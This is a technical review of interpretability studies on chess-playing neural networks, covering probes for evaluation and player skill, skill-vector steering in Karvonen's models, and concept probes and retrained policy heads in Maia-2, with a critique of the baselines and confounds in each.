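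The labels came from Stockfish 8, AlphaZero's opponent in its evaluation matches. Sandmann and colleagues explain that Stockfish used a handwritten evaluation function until version 12 in 2020. This function adds up terms such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. Many terms have separate middlegame and endgame values, which the function averages with weights that depend on how far the game has progressed. McGrath and colleagues probed for the individual terms and for the total score.

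"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" reports evidence that AlphaZero acquires human chess knowledge as it trains. The paper measures how well its probes fit by r², the share of the variation in the labels that a probe accounts for. As controls, it runs the same regressions on the network's raw input and on random targets.

Probes of this kind can show how much of a handwritten evaluation AlphaZero's layers contain. They provide little evidence about look-ahead, because the total score is a static evaluation, computed from the current position without trying any moves. A probe could predict this score perfectly from a network that represented only features of the current board. Engines' handwritten and learned evaluations also differ. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* probes another top engine's neural network in a similar way and compares its evaluations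 with those of the engine's handwritten function.

The total-score probe's errors may be more informative than its successes. McGrath and colleagues found that in the positions where the probe was furthest from Stockfish 8's score, one player could capture the other's queen. A static evaluation still counts most of the value of a queen that is about to be lost. The obvious explanation is that AlphaZero's activations already discount the queen, and the probe could not fully undo this. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they examined, so the pattern did not come from searching for a striking example.

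Discounting a queen that can be captured takes more than counting pieces. But the current position already includes whether the queen is attacked and whose turn it is. A network could learn from these facts that the queen is worth little without representing the capture itself, so this discounting fits a heuristic as well as it fits look-ahead.

### Material as a rival explanation

Material accounts for much of an evaluation, and any probe for who is winning can use it. McGrath and colleagues found that the relation also holds within AlphaZero when they regressed the output of its value head on the difference in the number of each type of piece. The fitted weights were close to the textbook values of 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Material began to predict the value head's output early in training, while mobility and king safety became important later.

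A high r² is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond a piece count, and positions where material and evaluation disagree are much more informative. Take a player who is 500 centipawns down in material but has a forced checkmate. By material alone, the winning chances are

1 / (1 + exp(0.00368 × 500)) ≈ 1 / 7.3 ≈ 14%

while the correct answer is close to 100%. A probe that had learned only to count pieces would be wrong by 86 percentage points.

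Averages over many positions can hide errors of this size. Suppose that 1% of test positions are like this one, that a piece-counting probe is exactly right on all the others, and that winning chances have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The mean squared error is then 0.01 × 0.86² ≈ 0.0074, compared with a total variance of 0.3² = 0.09. The probe's r² would be

1 − 0.0074 / 0.09 ≈ 0.92

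even though it gets every one of the informative positions badly wrong.

The minimum comparison for a probe is a regression on piece counts that uses the same training and test positions. A stronger comparison is to fit that regression first, subtract its predictions from the labels, and train the probe to predict the remainder. Another option is to test only on positions with equal material, for which a piece count always gives 50%.

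Even these comparisons leave out other simple features, such as how many moves each side has. A more demanding comparison could use features like those in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), which has language models write short programs that each turn a chess position into a number, then uses those numbers to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances. If such features predict the evaluation as well as a probe does, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network has computed anything more elaborate.

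The labels matter as much as the baseline. Stockfish 8's static score would rate the player with the forced mate as losing or nearly losing, unless its king-safety terms offset the deficit. A probe trained on that score can't show whether the activations represent the mate, because correctly predicting a win for that player would count as an error. Labels from a modern engine with search, like those Ruoss and colleagues used, avoid this problem in most tactical positions.

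Stockfish's evaluations may be unreliable labels in some quiet positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports that its transformers recognise trapped pieces and fortresses that top traditional engines struggle with. A trapped piece counts fully towards material but does almost nothing. A fortress is a defensive set-up that a side with less material can hold indefinitely. These positions are natural test cases because a piece count is misleading, but Stockfish may misjudge them too. If it does, a network that evaluates a fortress correctly would look inaccurate. Researchers would need labels from deeper analysis or from human experts.

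Composed chess problems also present Leela's value head with positions where ordinary cues are misleading. These problems are part of the dispute over pattern recognition discussed later.

### Models trained only on moves

No one appears to have published a probe for engine evaluations or game results in a chess model trained on transcripts, or in an Othello network trained on strong play. We therefore don't know whether these networks evaluate positions, although doing so should help them predict moves in human games.

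Material balance, at least, should be available in Karvonen's models, since his probes recover nearly every piece. The closest direct test is a small personal project, *ChessGPT*, in which Gillin (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on about 40,000 Lichess games between players rated 1800 or higher. Linear probes predicted the number of pieces of each type and the material balance in pawns with low error. The error was lowest in the early-middle layers, where probes for the pieces' locations also did best. This is what one would expect if the material probe simply adds up the pieces.

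Gillin gives no baseline for the material probe, and a low average error can mean little because material is level or nearly level in much of an ordinary game. A probe that always predicted zero would often be right. Gillin also probed for tactical themes such as forks and pins, with disappointing results. Accuracy tended to rise in later layers, but the model and its training set were so small that we can infer little from this about larger models.

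An evaluation probe would need to label positions from the perspective of the player to move, for the same reason that linear probes for Othello discs needed the labels "mine" and "yours". *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes for the pieces in chess models also fail when the labels are "white" and "black". A researcher who labelled every position from White's point of view could easily miss an evaluation that the model contains.

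A probe can be trained to predict the game's result without an engine, but the result also depends on the players' strength, since a stronger player tends to win even from a level position. Karvonen's models estimate the players' strength from their moves, so a probe could predict the result from that estimate alone. Engine evaluations avoid this problem, and researchers can also compare positions where both players have similar ratings.

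Probing experiments should also control for the stage of the game. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, features extracted from the first layer of a chess model reconstructed the board with an F1 score of only 0.01, excluding pieces still on their starting squares. Including those pieces raised the score to 0.52, because a token's place in the game record is enough to guess most of the board in early positions. A probe for evaluation should therefore outperform a baseline probe that receives only the move number and the piece counts.

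Othello might allow a cleaner experiment than chess. The player with more discs at the end wins, but having fewer is often better in the middle of a game, because a player with few discs tends to have more moves available. Disc count therefore diverges from evaluation much more often than material does in chess. However, the network would have to learn from competitive games, and the one that Li and colleagues trained on championship games represented the board relatively poorly. A larger set of games between strong Othello programs would solve this.

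### Testing whether the evaluation affects the move

Finding an evaluation in the activations would not show that the network uses it to choose a move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* describes separate value and policy heads in Leela's newer BT4 network. The value head averages the vectors of all 64 squares and predicts a win, draw or loss. The policy head scores each move by multiplying a representation of the square a piece leaves by one of the square it moves to. The two heads can therefore rely on different directions in the same vectors.

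A causal test would add an evaluation direction to the activations in a middle layer and measure how the output changes. The direction could be the average difference in activations between winning and losing positions with the same material. A change in the policy head's moves would be more interesting than a change in the value head's output, which is expected because the value head is trained to evaluate positions.

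Predicting which moves should change takes some care. Suppose a network assigns a value Q(a) to each move a and prefers the highest. If an intervention adds the same amount δ to every value, the preferred move stays the same:

argmaxₐ [Q(a) + δ] = argmaxₐ Q(a)

A network that chooses moves entirely by comparing their values might still choose the same move after an edit that raises its evaluation of the whole position. To test whether a network compares values, a researcher has to change the value it gives to one continuation and check whether that continuation becomes more or less likely, while the probabilities of the others change only as the softmax requires.

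Models of human play allow a second kind of test, because people play differently when they are ahead. For example, they tend to trade pieces, since an extra piece matters more when few are left. Raising the evaluation in one of Karvonen's models without changing the board should therefore make equal trades more likely. A board probe would have to confirm that the edit had not added or removed a piece, and the model should still play legal moves.

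No one seems to have published either test for an evaluation direction. Sandmann and colleagues steer Leela with directions for other chess concepts, as covered later. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* is the closest study of a value output. It examines absolute pins in the largest of Ruoss and colleagues' transformers. A piece is absolutely pinned when it can't legally move because moving would expose its king to a bishop, rook or queen. A linear probe detected pins much better from the network's activations than from the raw board or an untrained network, and better than a probe trained on random labels.

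Changing the activations along the pin direction changed the predicted value, but this is weak evidence that the network uses pins in its evaluations. A placebo direction, which represented whether a king and a bishop, rook or queen were lined up at all, changed the value even more at the same strength, although it was almost at right angles to the pin direction. Testing a random direction would not have been enough to expose this problem, because the network plausibly responds to what the placebo represents. For an evaluation probe, the equivalent placebo would be a direction for material balance.

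The move the network recommended also rarely changed, although its most probable range of winning chances changed much more often. Each of the 128 ranges is only about 0.8 percentage points wide, so a very small shift can change the most probable range without changing the best move. In both the largest and the smallest transformer, the intervention had its largest effect at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate. An evaluation experiment that intervened only at the layer with the most accurate probe could therefore miss the layers where an evaluation has the most effect.

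## Does a network trained on human games infer how strong the players are?

The moves in a human game depend on the players' strength as well as the board position, and neither appears in the list of moves. Some models of human play receive the players' strength as input. For example, Allie, the model described in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), takes a sequence of moves preceded by an encoding of both players' ratings. Karvonen's chess models never receive a rating, so anything they represent about the players' strength has to come from the moves.

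Estimating a player's strength can help a model predict their moves. Suppose, as an invented example, that a player can capture a knight for free, and that strong players do so 95% of the time and weak players 60% of the time. If both kinds of player are equally common, a model that can't distinguish them does best by giving the capture a probability of 77.5%. The training loss for a move is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and here it would average 0.53. If the model could distinguish strong players from weak ones, the loss would average 0.44, about 18% less.

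The same example shows how moves reveal strength. Weak players miss the capture 40% of the time and strong players 5%, so a miss makes the odds that the player is weak eight times as high. Most moves are much less informative, but over a long game their effects on the odds multiply.

### How well the probes predict ratings

Karvonen first trained linear probes to predict White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35, because skill is hard to judge early in a game. (A turn is one move by each player.) The probe on the trained network was off by 150 Elo points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on a randomly initialised network.

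Most of the games have ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even an uninformed guess is usually not far off. If about half of the ratings fall in this range and follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is roughly 175/0.674 ≈ 260. Always guessing the average would then give a mean error of about 0.8 × 260 ≈ 208 points. The random network's error of 215 points is close to this, so it may reflect almost no information about the players.

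An error of 150 points may also be close to the lowest achievable from a single game. Omori and Tadepalli (2024), in *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, trained a network to estimate ratings from 1.2 million Lichess games with a wider spread of ratings. Without clock times, its average error was 239 points, 31% less than the 346 points from always guessing the mean. Karvonen's probe had an error 30% lower than the random network's. The comparison is rough because the baselines and rating ranges differ, but it suggests that a model trained only to predict moves extracts a good part of the available information about skill. Adding clock times reduced Omori and Tadepalli's error to 182 points, so the moves don't contain all the evidence about a player's skill.

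To get around the narrow range, Karvonen trained probes to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The best probe on the 16-layer model was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on a random network. For the 8-layer model, the figures were 88.6% and 70.2%. This task is much easier than estimating a rating because it leaves out everyone in between, and a player with a 500-point lead has an expected score of about 95%.

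Karvonen doesn't report how many players were in each group. If 70% were in the lower group, a probe could get 70% right by always answering "low". The share is unlikely to be much higher than that, since a probe on the random network should then have done better. So the trained network's 90.5% is probably far above what a probe would get by always giving the more common answer.

Probes for skill are most accurate at the last layer, later than probes for the board. Karvonen suggests that the model estimates skill in parallel with computing the board and a range of possible moves, and that the estimate affects the choice of move in the final layers. A late peak would also make sense if the estimate depends on how good the moves were, which the model can't evaluate before it has computed the board. But the probe could also be partly inferring the rating from the predicted move, because the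 last layer's activations determine that move and the move depends on the model's estimate of skill.

Skill probes on the random networks also become more accurate in deeper layers, which Karvonen calls peculiar and doesn't explain. Unequal group sizes can't explain this, because the share of low-rated players is the same at every layer. Accuracy may rise because each layer of random attention mixes in more characters from the game record, which would make simple properties of the text, such as the number of captures or checks, easier to decode. No one seems to have tested this.

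### What the probe may be reading

Karvonen's blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), which preceded his paper, acknowledges that the model might be learning a feature that is mostly correlated with skill. Several features could fit this description, and they require very different amounts of chess knowledge.

The choice of opening is the simplest cue to a player's skill. Strong players tend to know different openings from beginners, and the opening is still part of the model's input at turn 25. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) trained a separate n-gram model for each of seven rating groups. These models predict each move from the previous four and do not represent the board. For each test game, they picked the group whose model gave the moves the highest probability. Using the first 16 moves, this identified the right group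 31.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance. Accuracy was highest for the strongest group (43.3%) and the weakest (37.2%).

Karvonen's classification task also leaves out the middle of the rating range, so the opening could account for part of its accuracy, but probably not all of it. His cut-offs are less extreme than those of Zhong and colleagues, whose weakest group is rated 1000 or below and whose strongest is rated 2250 or above. When Zhong and colleagues used the first 100 moves instead of the first 16, overall accuracy fell to 26.8%, and accuracy for the strongest group fell to 15.3%, barely above chance. Later moves surely contain evidence about skill, but most of it depends on the position, which an n-gram model can't take into account.

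Researchers could control for the opening directly by testing the skill probe on strong and weak players who chose the same one. They could also adapt Hewitt and Liang's control task by giving each opening a random label and training a probe to predict that label at turn 25. If the probe succeeded, the activations would still contain information about the opening, and the skill probe could be relying on it.

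A network might also infer a player's strength from blunders. In one game that Omori and Tadepalli describe, White moved a knight to f5, where a bishop could take it, and their network's estimate of White's rating fell from 1255 to 1241. To detect such a blunder, a model needs to know where the pieces are and which of them the opponent can capture, but it doesn't need a general sense of which positions are good.

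If the skill probe relies on the quality of every move, including quieter ones, then the model must represent something close to an evaluation, though no one has yet probed for one directly. This would be the most interesting explanation, but move quality in a single game is a noisy guide to rating. A student project at the Erdős Institute found no strong correlation between Elo and engine-measured performance in a single game, though using several games per player gave much better results. The project was small, and the correlation would presumably be stronger for players 500 points apart.

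To separate these explanations, researchers could replace White's latest move with a blunder in one copy of the game record and with a sound but rarely played move in another. If the probe's estimate fell equally in both copies, the probe would be responding to unfamiliarity rather than quality. They could also collect positions where the same text, such as "Nf5", is a good move in some and a blunder in others. The probe's estimates should differ between these two groups if it responds to move quality rather than to the text alone.

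A baseline made of simple features would help too. *Predicting chess player rating based on a single game* predicts a player's rating bracket from 30 features of play. Researchers could fit such a model to Karvonen's games, subtract its predictions from the ratings, and test whether the activations predict the difference. If they did, the model would have to contain evidence about skill that the features miss.

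The opponent's moves are another confound. The probe's label is White's rating, but the game record also contains Black's moves, and Lichess usually pairs players of similar strength. A probe could therefore predict White's rating reasonably well from Black's blunders. Testing the probe on games between players with very different ratings would show whether the model estimates each player's strength separately.

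No one appears to have replicated the skill probe independently. Karvonen's two models differ in depth but learned from the same games. Jiao and colleagues study skill in Maia-2, but they give the model a rating as input and vary it, so their work doesn't test whether a network infers skill from moves.

### Adding and subtracting a skill vector

To test whether the model uses its estimate of skill, Karvonen constructed a skill vector and added it to the activations in four steps:

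1. Take 2,000 games by highly rated players and average the activations between turns 25 and 35, separately for each layer.
2. Do the same for 2,000 games by low-rated players.
3. Subtract the low-skill average from the high-skill average.
4. Multiply the result by a strength α and add it to the activations in a range of layers.

A negative α makes the model play worse. The vector comes from the middle of the game, but Karvonen added it at every character of the game record, so it also affected the opening and the endgame. He used only values of α at which more than 98% of the model's moves were still legal.

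For each setting, the models played 5,000 games against Stockfish 16 at level 0, its weakest, rated about 1300. The win rates below count a draw as half a win.

| Model and starting position | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
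| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The difference between adding and subtracting the vector is easier to see in Elo, where a win rate p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1−p)) points. In games from the normal starting position, adding the vector raises the 16-layer model's Elo by only about 23 points, while subtracting it lowers it by about 490. In games that start after 20 random moves, adding it raises Elo by about 230.

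Karvonen attributes the small gain from the normal start to the average rating in the training games, 1690, which is higher than the model's own level. When the model predicts moves for an average player, it is already playing about as well as it can. The gain is also a little uncertain. It is about three times the standard error for 5,000 games, but Karvonen reports the best results from the strengths and layers he tried, which tends to favour settings that did well by chance.

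The fall from 69.6% to 11.9% is less informative than its size suggests, because many changes to a network's activations would make it play worse. The high share of legal moves rules out a complete breakdown, but a model can become much weaker while still following the rules. The comparison with addition is also uneven, because the best positive setting for the 16-layer model added the vector in five layers, while the best negative setting subtracted it in fifteen, both with α = 0.1.

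Karvonen reports no test with random vectors. When Sandmann and colleagues steer Leela, they compare each concept's vector with 50 random ones and choose the strength for each random vector by the same procedure. Even this may not be enough, as the placebo direction in *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* showed. A difference between averages contains everything that distinguishes the two groups of games, which could include typical openings and the amount of material left on the board, as well as skill. Suitable placebos would be vectors built the same way from games that differ in their openings or amount of material.

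The improvement after random moves is much harder to attribute to general damage, because a random disturbance could easily reduce a win rate but is very unlikely to raise it from 16.7% to 43.2%. This is the best evidence that information about skill, or something closely related to it, affects which move the model chooses.

Karvonen also made a skill vector from the probe's weights. After random moves, adding this vector raised the 16-layer model's win rate to 42.2%, nearly as high as adding the difference between averages did. The 8-layer model reached only 24.7%, compared with 31.3% using the difference between averages. Karvonen concludes that the difference between averages works better in all his skill tests, but his figures for subtraction contradict this. From the normal start, subtracting the probe's vector reduced the win rates to 7.9% and 3.8%, while subtracting the difference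 between averages reduced them only to 11.9% and 5.5%.

The two vectors generally point in different directions. If the activations in both groups follow a multivariate normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to

w = Σ⁻¹(x̄_high − x̄_low)

where x̄_high and x̄_low are the average activations for the two groups. The factor Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot within each group, because these are unreliable for classification. The later layers may still depend on those directions. An accurate probe can therefore produce a poor steering vector, and a push along its weights may move the activations in ways that seldom occur in normal games. This could explain why the probe's vector is good at making the model worse but less good at making it better.

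### Why random openings make the model play badly

The 16-layer model's win rate falls from 69.6% to 16.7% when the game starts with 20 random moves. Stockfish scored 81.2% against a weaker setting of itself both from the normal start and after 20 random moves, so random positions don't generally reduce the stronger player's advantage. The model's drop must come from how it responds to these games.

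In a follow-up post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, Karvonen argues that the model predicts weak moves because the opening looks like the work of weak players, rather than because the model has learned too little about chess to cope with unfamiliar positions. The model's task is to predict the next character, not to win, and if the players had really chosen those first 20 moves, they would probably be beginners.

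Even modest evidence from each move would be enough for this inference. Suppose each of White's ten random moves is twice as likely to come from a weak player as from a strong one. Together they multiply the odds that White is weak by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the odds started even, the probability that White is weak rises to 99.9%.

Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games that began with random moves, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. This fits his explanation, but the probe has only two classes and he trained it on ordinary games, so it might classify many kinds of strange input as low-skill. The steering result is better evidence, because pushing activations towards those of strong players' games restores much of the lost strength.

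Even so, the vector may partly make an unfamiliar game look familiar, rather than restore a high estimate of skill, because games by strong players might resemble the rest of the training data more closely than games with random openings do. An experiment could separate the two explanations by starting games with 20 rare but sound moves chosen with an engine. The model should play well after these moves if it played badly because it inferred weak players, but it should still play badly if the problem is unfamiliarity. In that second case, adding the skill vector might still help.

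The vector restores only about half of the lost win rate. Karvonen says it is hard to tell whether this is because the model generalises poorly to unusual positions or because adding a vector is too crude. Balogh and Jelasity's attack forced illegal moves from a chess model more often after 20 random moves than after ordinary openings, which is some evidence for poor generalisation. Imitating weak players doesn't explain the illegal moves well, since beginners' recorded games on Lichess contain only legal moves.

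### A different choice or deeper calculation?

Better play after steering doesn't mean that the model calculates further ahead. Suppose that in some position strong players choose the best move 60% of the time and weak players 20% of the time, and that the model has learned both figures. Its prediction is then

P(best move) = 0.6 × P(strong) + 0.2 × P(weak)

If the skill vector raises P(strong) from 1% to 90%, the probability of the best move rises from about 20% to 56%. The model plays much better, but only because it gives more weight to something it had already computed.

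The layers in which the vector works are some evidence for this account. In the 16-layer model, the probe's vector works best when applied only to layers 13 to 15, after the board probes have reached their peak accuracy. That leaves few layers for extra calculation, yet the win rate after random moves rises almost as much as with the other vector. Still, the earlier layers might already calculate continuations whatever the estimated skill, and the last few layers might control how much those continuations affect the move.

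In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) ran a related test on Maia-3, which receives ratings directly as input. He set the rating to values from 700 to 2500 and, at each one, removed each of the model's 128 attention heads in turn to measure how much the score of a particular move changed. He then averaged the layer numbers of the heads, weighted by the size of these changes. As the rating rose, this average moved deeper into the eight-layer network, by 0.88 layers for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for similar attacks by other pieces.

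The average also moved deeper for blunders, which became less likely as the rating rose, so growing confidence in a move can't explain the shift. A higher rating therefore seems to change the processing itself, as well as the final choice of move. But the shift was not larger for puzzles that require longer calculation. Compared with the best alternative move in the same position, the solution's average moved an extra 0.154 layers for checkmates in one, 0.098 for checkmates in two and 0.115 for checkmates in three, with overlapping confidence intervals. If higher ratings made the network calculate further ahead, one might expect a larger shift for the longer checkmates. However, Litman's method measures where in the network attention heads matter, which may have little to do with how many future moves the network represents.

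A more direct test would apply Karvonen's skill vector to tactical positions and record how the unsteered model ranked the correct move. If steering mainly promotes moves that were already near the top, the simpler explanation is that it changes which of those moves the model picks. Deeper calculation becomes more plausible if the steered model also picks correct moves to which the unsteered model gave a very low probability, and does so more often when the solution depends on a long forced line. Researchers would then need to look for the later moves of that line in the activations, with and without the vector.

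## When a network plays like a weaker player, does it know less?

Karvonen's skill vector improved a chess model's play, but that result doesn't show whether the vector changed what the model computed or only which move it chose. The same question applies to networks built to imitate weak players. When such a network predicts a blunder, it may not represent the threat that makes the move a blunder. Or it may represent the threat and still give the blunder the highest probability, because a weak player would probably choose it.

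Jiao and colleagues tested these two explanations in Maia-2. They distinguish encoding knowledge, which they measure by how accurately a linear probe can decode it, from using it to choose a move. Maia-2 takes the players' ratings as part of its input, so the researchers could change the rating while keeping the position and the weights fixed.

### How the rating enters Maia-2

The original Maia was a set of nine separate networks, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900. Their predictions often didn't progress sensibly with rating, and one network might pick a good move that the next one up didn't. The probability assigned to the best move rose with each rating level in only about 1% of test positions. Tang and colleagues replaced the set with Maia-2, a single network of 23 million parameters, which raised that share to 27%.

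Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and has a learned vector for each band. Its convolutional layers produce eight feature maps, which two transformer blocks process as tokens. The network then averages the tokens into one vector of 1,024 numbers, which the policy, value and auxiliary heads all take as input.

The ratings enter only in the transformer blocks. In attention, each token has a query vector, and comparing it with the other tokens' key vectors determines how much information flows from each of them. Maia-2 adds the same rating-dependent term to every query:

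Q* = Q + (e_mover ⊕ e_opponent)W

Here e_mover and e_opponent are the vectors for the two players' bands, ⊕ joins them end to end, and W is a learned matrix. Changing the rating therefore changes how the network combines the feature maps, but can't change the maps themselves. The policy head doesn't receive the rating separately, so the same weights turn the final vector into move scores for both beginners and experts.

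Changing the rating of the player to move alters the network's predicted move in up to 22% of positions, compared with up to 6% for the opponent's rating. The probabilities the network assigns to moves change more gradually. In one puzzle with a checkmate in one move, Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the mating move rose from 22% at a rating of 1100 to 45% at 1900, and that it was the network's top choice only from 1500 upwards.

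### What the probes found at each rating

Jiao and colleagues gave both players the same rating and looked for positions where raising it changes Maia-2's top move from an inferior one to the engine's best move, and raising it further never changes it back. They found 2.28 million and kept the 1.15 million in which Maia-2's top move at the lowest rating band is a blunder, meaning it reduces the player's winning chances by more than 10 percentage points.

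They then defined 172 concepts that a program can label as true or false from the current board. Of the 172, 128 concern threats on a single square. For example, one is true when an opposing piece on d4 has more attackers than defenders, and another is true when the mover's own piece there does. The other 44 include forks, pins, the safety of the king and queen, and control of open files. The concepts are relevant to the blunders, since in 93.6% of the positions the higher-rated prediction deals correctly with at least one concept that the lower-rated prediction doesn't, for instance by moving a threatened piece to safety.

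Jiao and colleagues trained two linear probes for every concept and band, one on the averaged tokens after the first transformer block and one on those after the second, for a total of 3,784 probes. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 11 bands was only 0.57 percentage points.

Separate probes could hide a change in how the network represents a concept, because each one can adapt to its own band. So the researchers also tested every probe on the other ten bands without retraining it, and average accuracy fell by only about 0.4 points. In the hardest case, probes trained on the highest band and tested on the lowest were still 93.2% and 92.8% accurate after the two blocks. Their accuracy was only modestly lower than the matched probes' average, but they made about 70% more errors. The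 representation changes with the rating, although most of the information about these concepts remains in the same directions.

These results count against the idea that Maia-2 blunders at low ratings because it no longer represents the relevant threats.

### Is 96% impressive?

Each concept is present in half the positions, so a probe that guessed or always gave the same answer would score about 50%, far below 96%. But Jiao and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network or with probes trained on the raw board, and such baselines might score highly for these concepts.

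Take the concept that an opposing piece on d4 has more attackers than defenders. A probe could ignore attackers and defenders altogether and check only whether an opposing piece stands on d4. This rule is right in every position where the concept is true. It is also right whenever the concept is false because no opposing piece is there. If the opponent has 12 pieces left, one stands on an average square about 19% of the time. Suppose, then, that an opposing piece stands on d4 in 20% of the positions where the concept is false. The rule's accuracy is

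(100% + 80%) / 2 = 90%

and a linear probe on the raw board could achieve it. On these assumptions, only 6 of the 46 points above chance would require information about attackers and defenders. The true figure will vary by square and concept, but almost three-quarters of the concepts have this form.

The lack of baselines matters less for the comparison between ratings, because even an easy concept could have been lost in the lowest band, and it remained decodable. However, Maia-2's design makes a large loss of information unlikely. The convolutional blocks process the board before the rating enters, and the two transformer blocks add their updates to that result through the residual stream. To remove a threat from the final vector, the transformer blocks would have to cancel or drown out existing information.

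Training also discourages the networks from discarding this information at low ratings. The auxiliary head has to output the legal moves at every rating, and it takes the same vector as the policy head. Some of the concepts, such as whether the player to move can capture the queen, follow directly from the list of legal moves. A network that lost them at low ratings would do worse on one of its training targets.

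Maia-3 would provide a harder test. Monroe and colleagues attach the two players' rating vectors to all 64 square tokens at the input, so the rating can influence every layer. Such a network could stop computing certain threats when the rating is low. If the same 172 concepts remained equally decodable in Maia-3, that would be stronger evidence about how networks imitate weaker players.

Even in Maia-2, though, the rating affects how well probes can decode the overall evaluation. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict Stockfish's evaluation from the network's activations before and after the transformer blocks. After the blocks, these probes were more accurate at higher ratings, while the accuracy of probes for simpler concepts, such as owning two bishops, stayed about the same. The evaluation was easier to decode before the blocks, where the rating can't have any effect. So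 the network had already computed much of the evaluation by then, and the blocks made it harder to decode, especially at low ratings.

This could mean that Maia-2 discards knowledge that a weak player lacks. But the final vector also feeds the value head, which predicts the result of a game between players of the given ratings. An extra pawn is less likely to decide the game when both players often blunder, so a good prediction for beginners should follow Stockfish's evaluation less closely. The poorer decoding of Stockfish's evaluation could therefore come from this difference in what the network predicts, from a loss of knowledge, or from both.

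### Recovering the better move

It may seem odd that a change of rating can reverse the choice of move while the probes' answers stay almost the same. If z is the final vector, the policy head prefers the best move to the blunder when

(w_best − w_blunder) · z + (b_best − b_blunder) > 0

where each move has its own weights w and a constant b, called its bias. Raising the rating changes only z. A concept probe computes v · z for some other direction v, so any change in z at right angles to v leaves its answer unaffected, even if the change makes the expression above switch from negative to positive. With 1,024 dimensions, there is plenty of room for such changes.

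To test whether the low-rating vectors could support better moves, Jiao and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed and retrained only the policy head, which contains 8.2% of Maia-2's parameters. They trained a separate head for each concept, with the vectors from all 11 bands as input and the best move as the correct answer. They used a position only if the concept was present, the best move addressed it, and the lowest band's blunder did not. Seventy-one concepts had enough such positions.

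They also tried steering with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers often find features that correspond to recognisable concepts.

The autoencoder used for steering had 16,384 features. For each concept, the researchers ranked the features by how well their activity distinguished positions with the concept from those without it. They multiplied the activity of up to 20 top-ranked features by a factor between 2 and 20 and put the result back into the second transformer block. They did not change the policy head. As a control, they repeated the procedure with randomly chosen features.

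| Predictions on held-out positions | Original Maia-2 | Random features | Concept features | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move, ratings below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| Best move, ratings 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Blunders | 52.5% | 47.3% | 32.1% | 8.0% |
| Moves that ignore the concept | 93.7% | 83.8% | 48.6% | 4.1% |

The last two rows cover only the ratings at which the original network doesn't yet play the best move. The original network's accuracy below 1200 is above zero because that group combines two of the 11 bands. In the lowest band, every prediction is a blunder by construction, but in the band from 1100 to 1199, the network already predicts the best move in some positions.

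Retraining the head closed most of the gap between low and high ratings without making the high-rating predictions worse. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the better decisions were already available in the low-rating vectors, because a linear head can only reweight what those vectors contain.

### Did the network know the move?

The conclusion is correct if "available" means that the vector contains enough information to work out the move. But this is a weak sense of knowing, because a diagram of the position also contains enough information, and finding the best move from it is still difficult. The new policy head has nearly two million weights and learned from examples of the right answer, so it may have supplied some of the missing chess knowledge itself. Hewitt and Liang raised the same problem for probes.

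In the first of two controls, Jiao and colleagues tested each retrained head on positions selected for other concepts. On average, the heads did worse than the original head in every rating group except the lowest. If retraining had simply produced a stronger general policy, they should have done better on these positions too.

The second control tested whether the heads had learned special corrections for low-rating vectors. The researchers trained new heads only on vectors from the highest band and tested them on all the others. Best-move accuracy for ratings below 1200 was still 80.0%, close to the 82.8% for heads trained on every band. The same weights therefore work across ratings, which supports the probe results.

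Neither control rules out a shortcut created by the choice of positions. For example, in every position used to train and test the head for threats against the mover's own piece on d4, the best move saves that piece, usually by moving or defending it. The head could do much better just by raising the score of every move that starts on d4. It could do this without detecting the threat, by raising bias terms, which are the same in every position. For threats against an opposing piece on d4, the head could raise the scores of moves that end there, which are often only one or two legal captures.

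A head that had learned this shortcut would pass both controls. It would do badly when the important threat was on another square, as the heads did in the first control. It would also transfer from high ratings to low ones, because the best move addresses the concept at every rating. The shortcut can't explain the whole rise from 14.4% to 82.8%, since the head still has to choose the exact move and some concepts, such as forks, don't specify a square. But no one knows how much of the rise it does explain.

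Three further tests would help:

- Retrain only the bias terms. Any improvement would have to come from the choice of positions, because biases contain no information about a particular board.
- Train the same kind of head on the raw board or on an untrained network's vectors. This would show how much chess a linear layer can learn from the examples.
- Test the heads on positions where the concept is present but the best move ignores it, for instance because the player can give checkmate instead of saving a threatened piece. A head that relied on the shortcut would save the piece.

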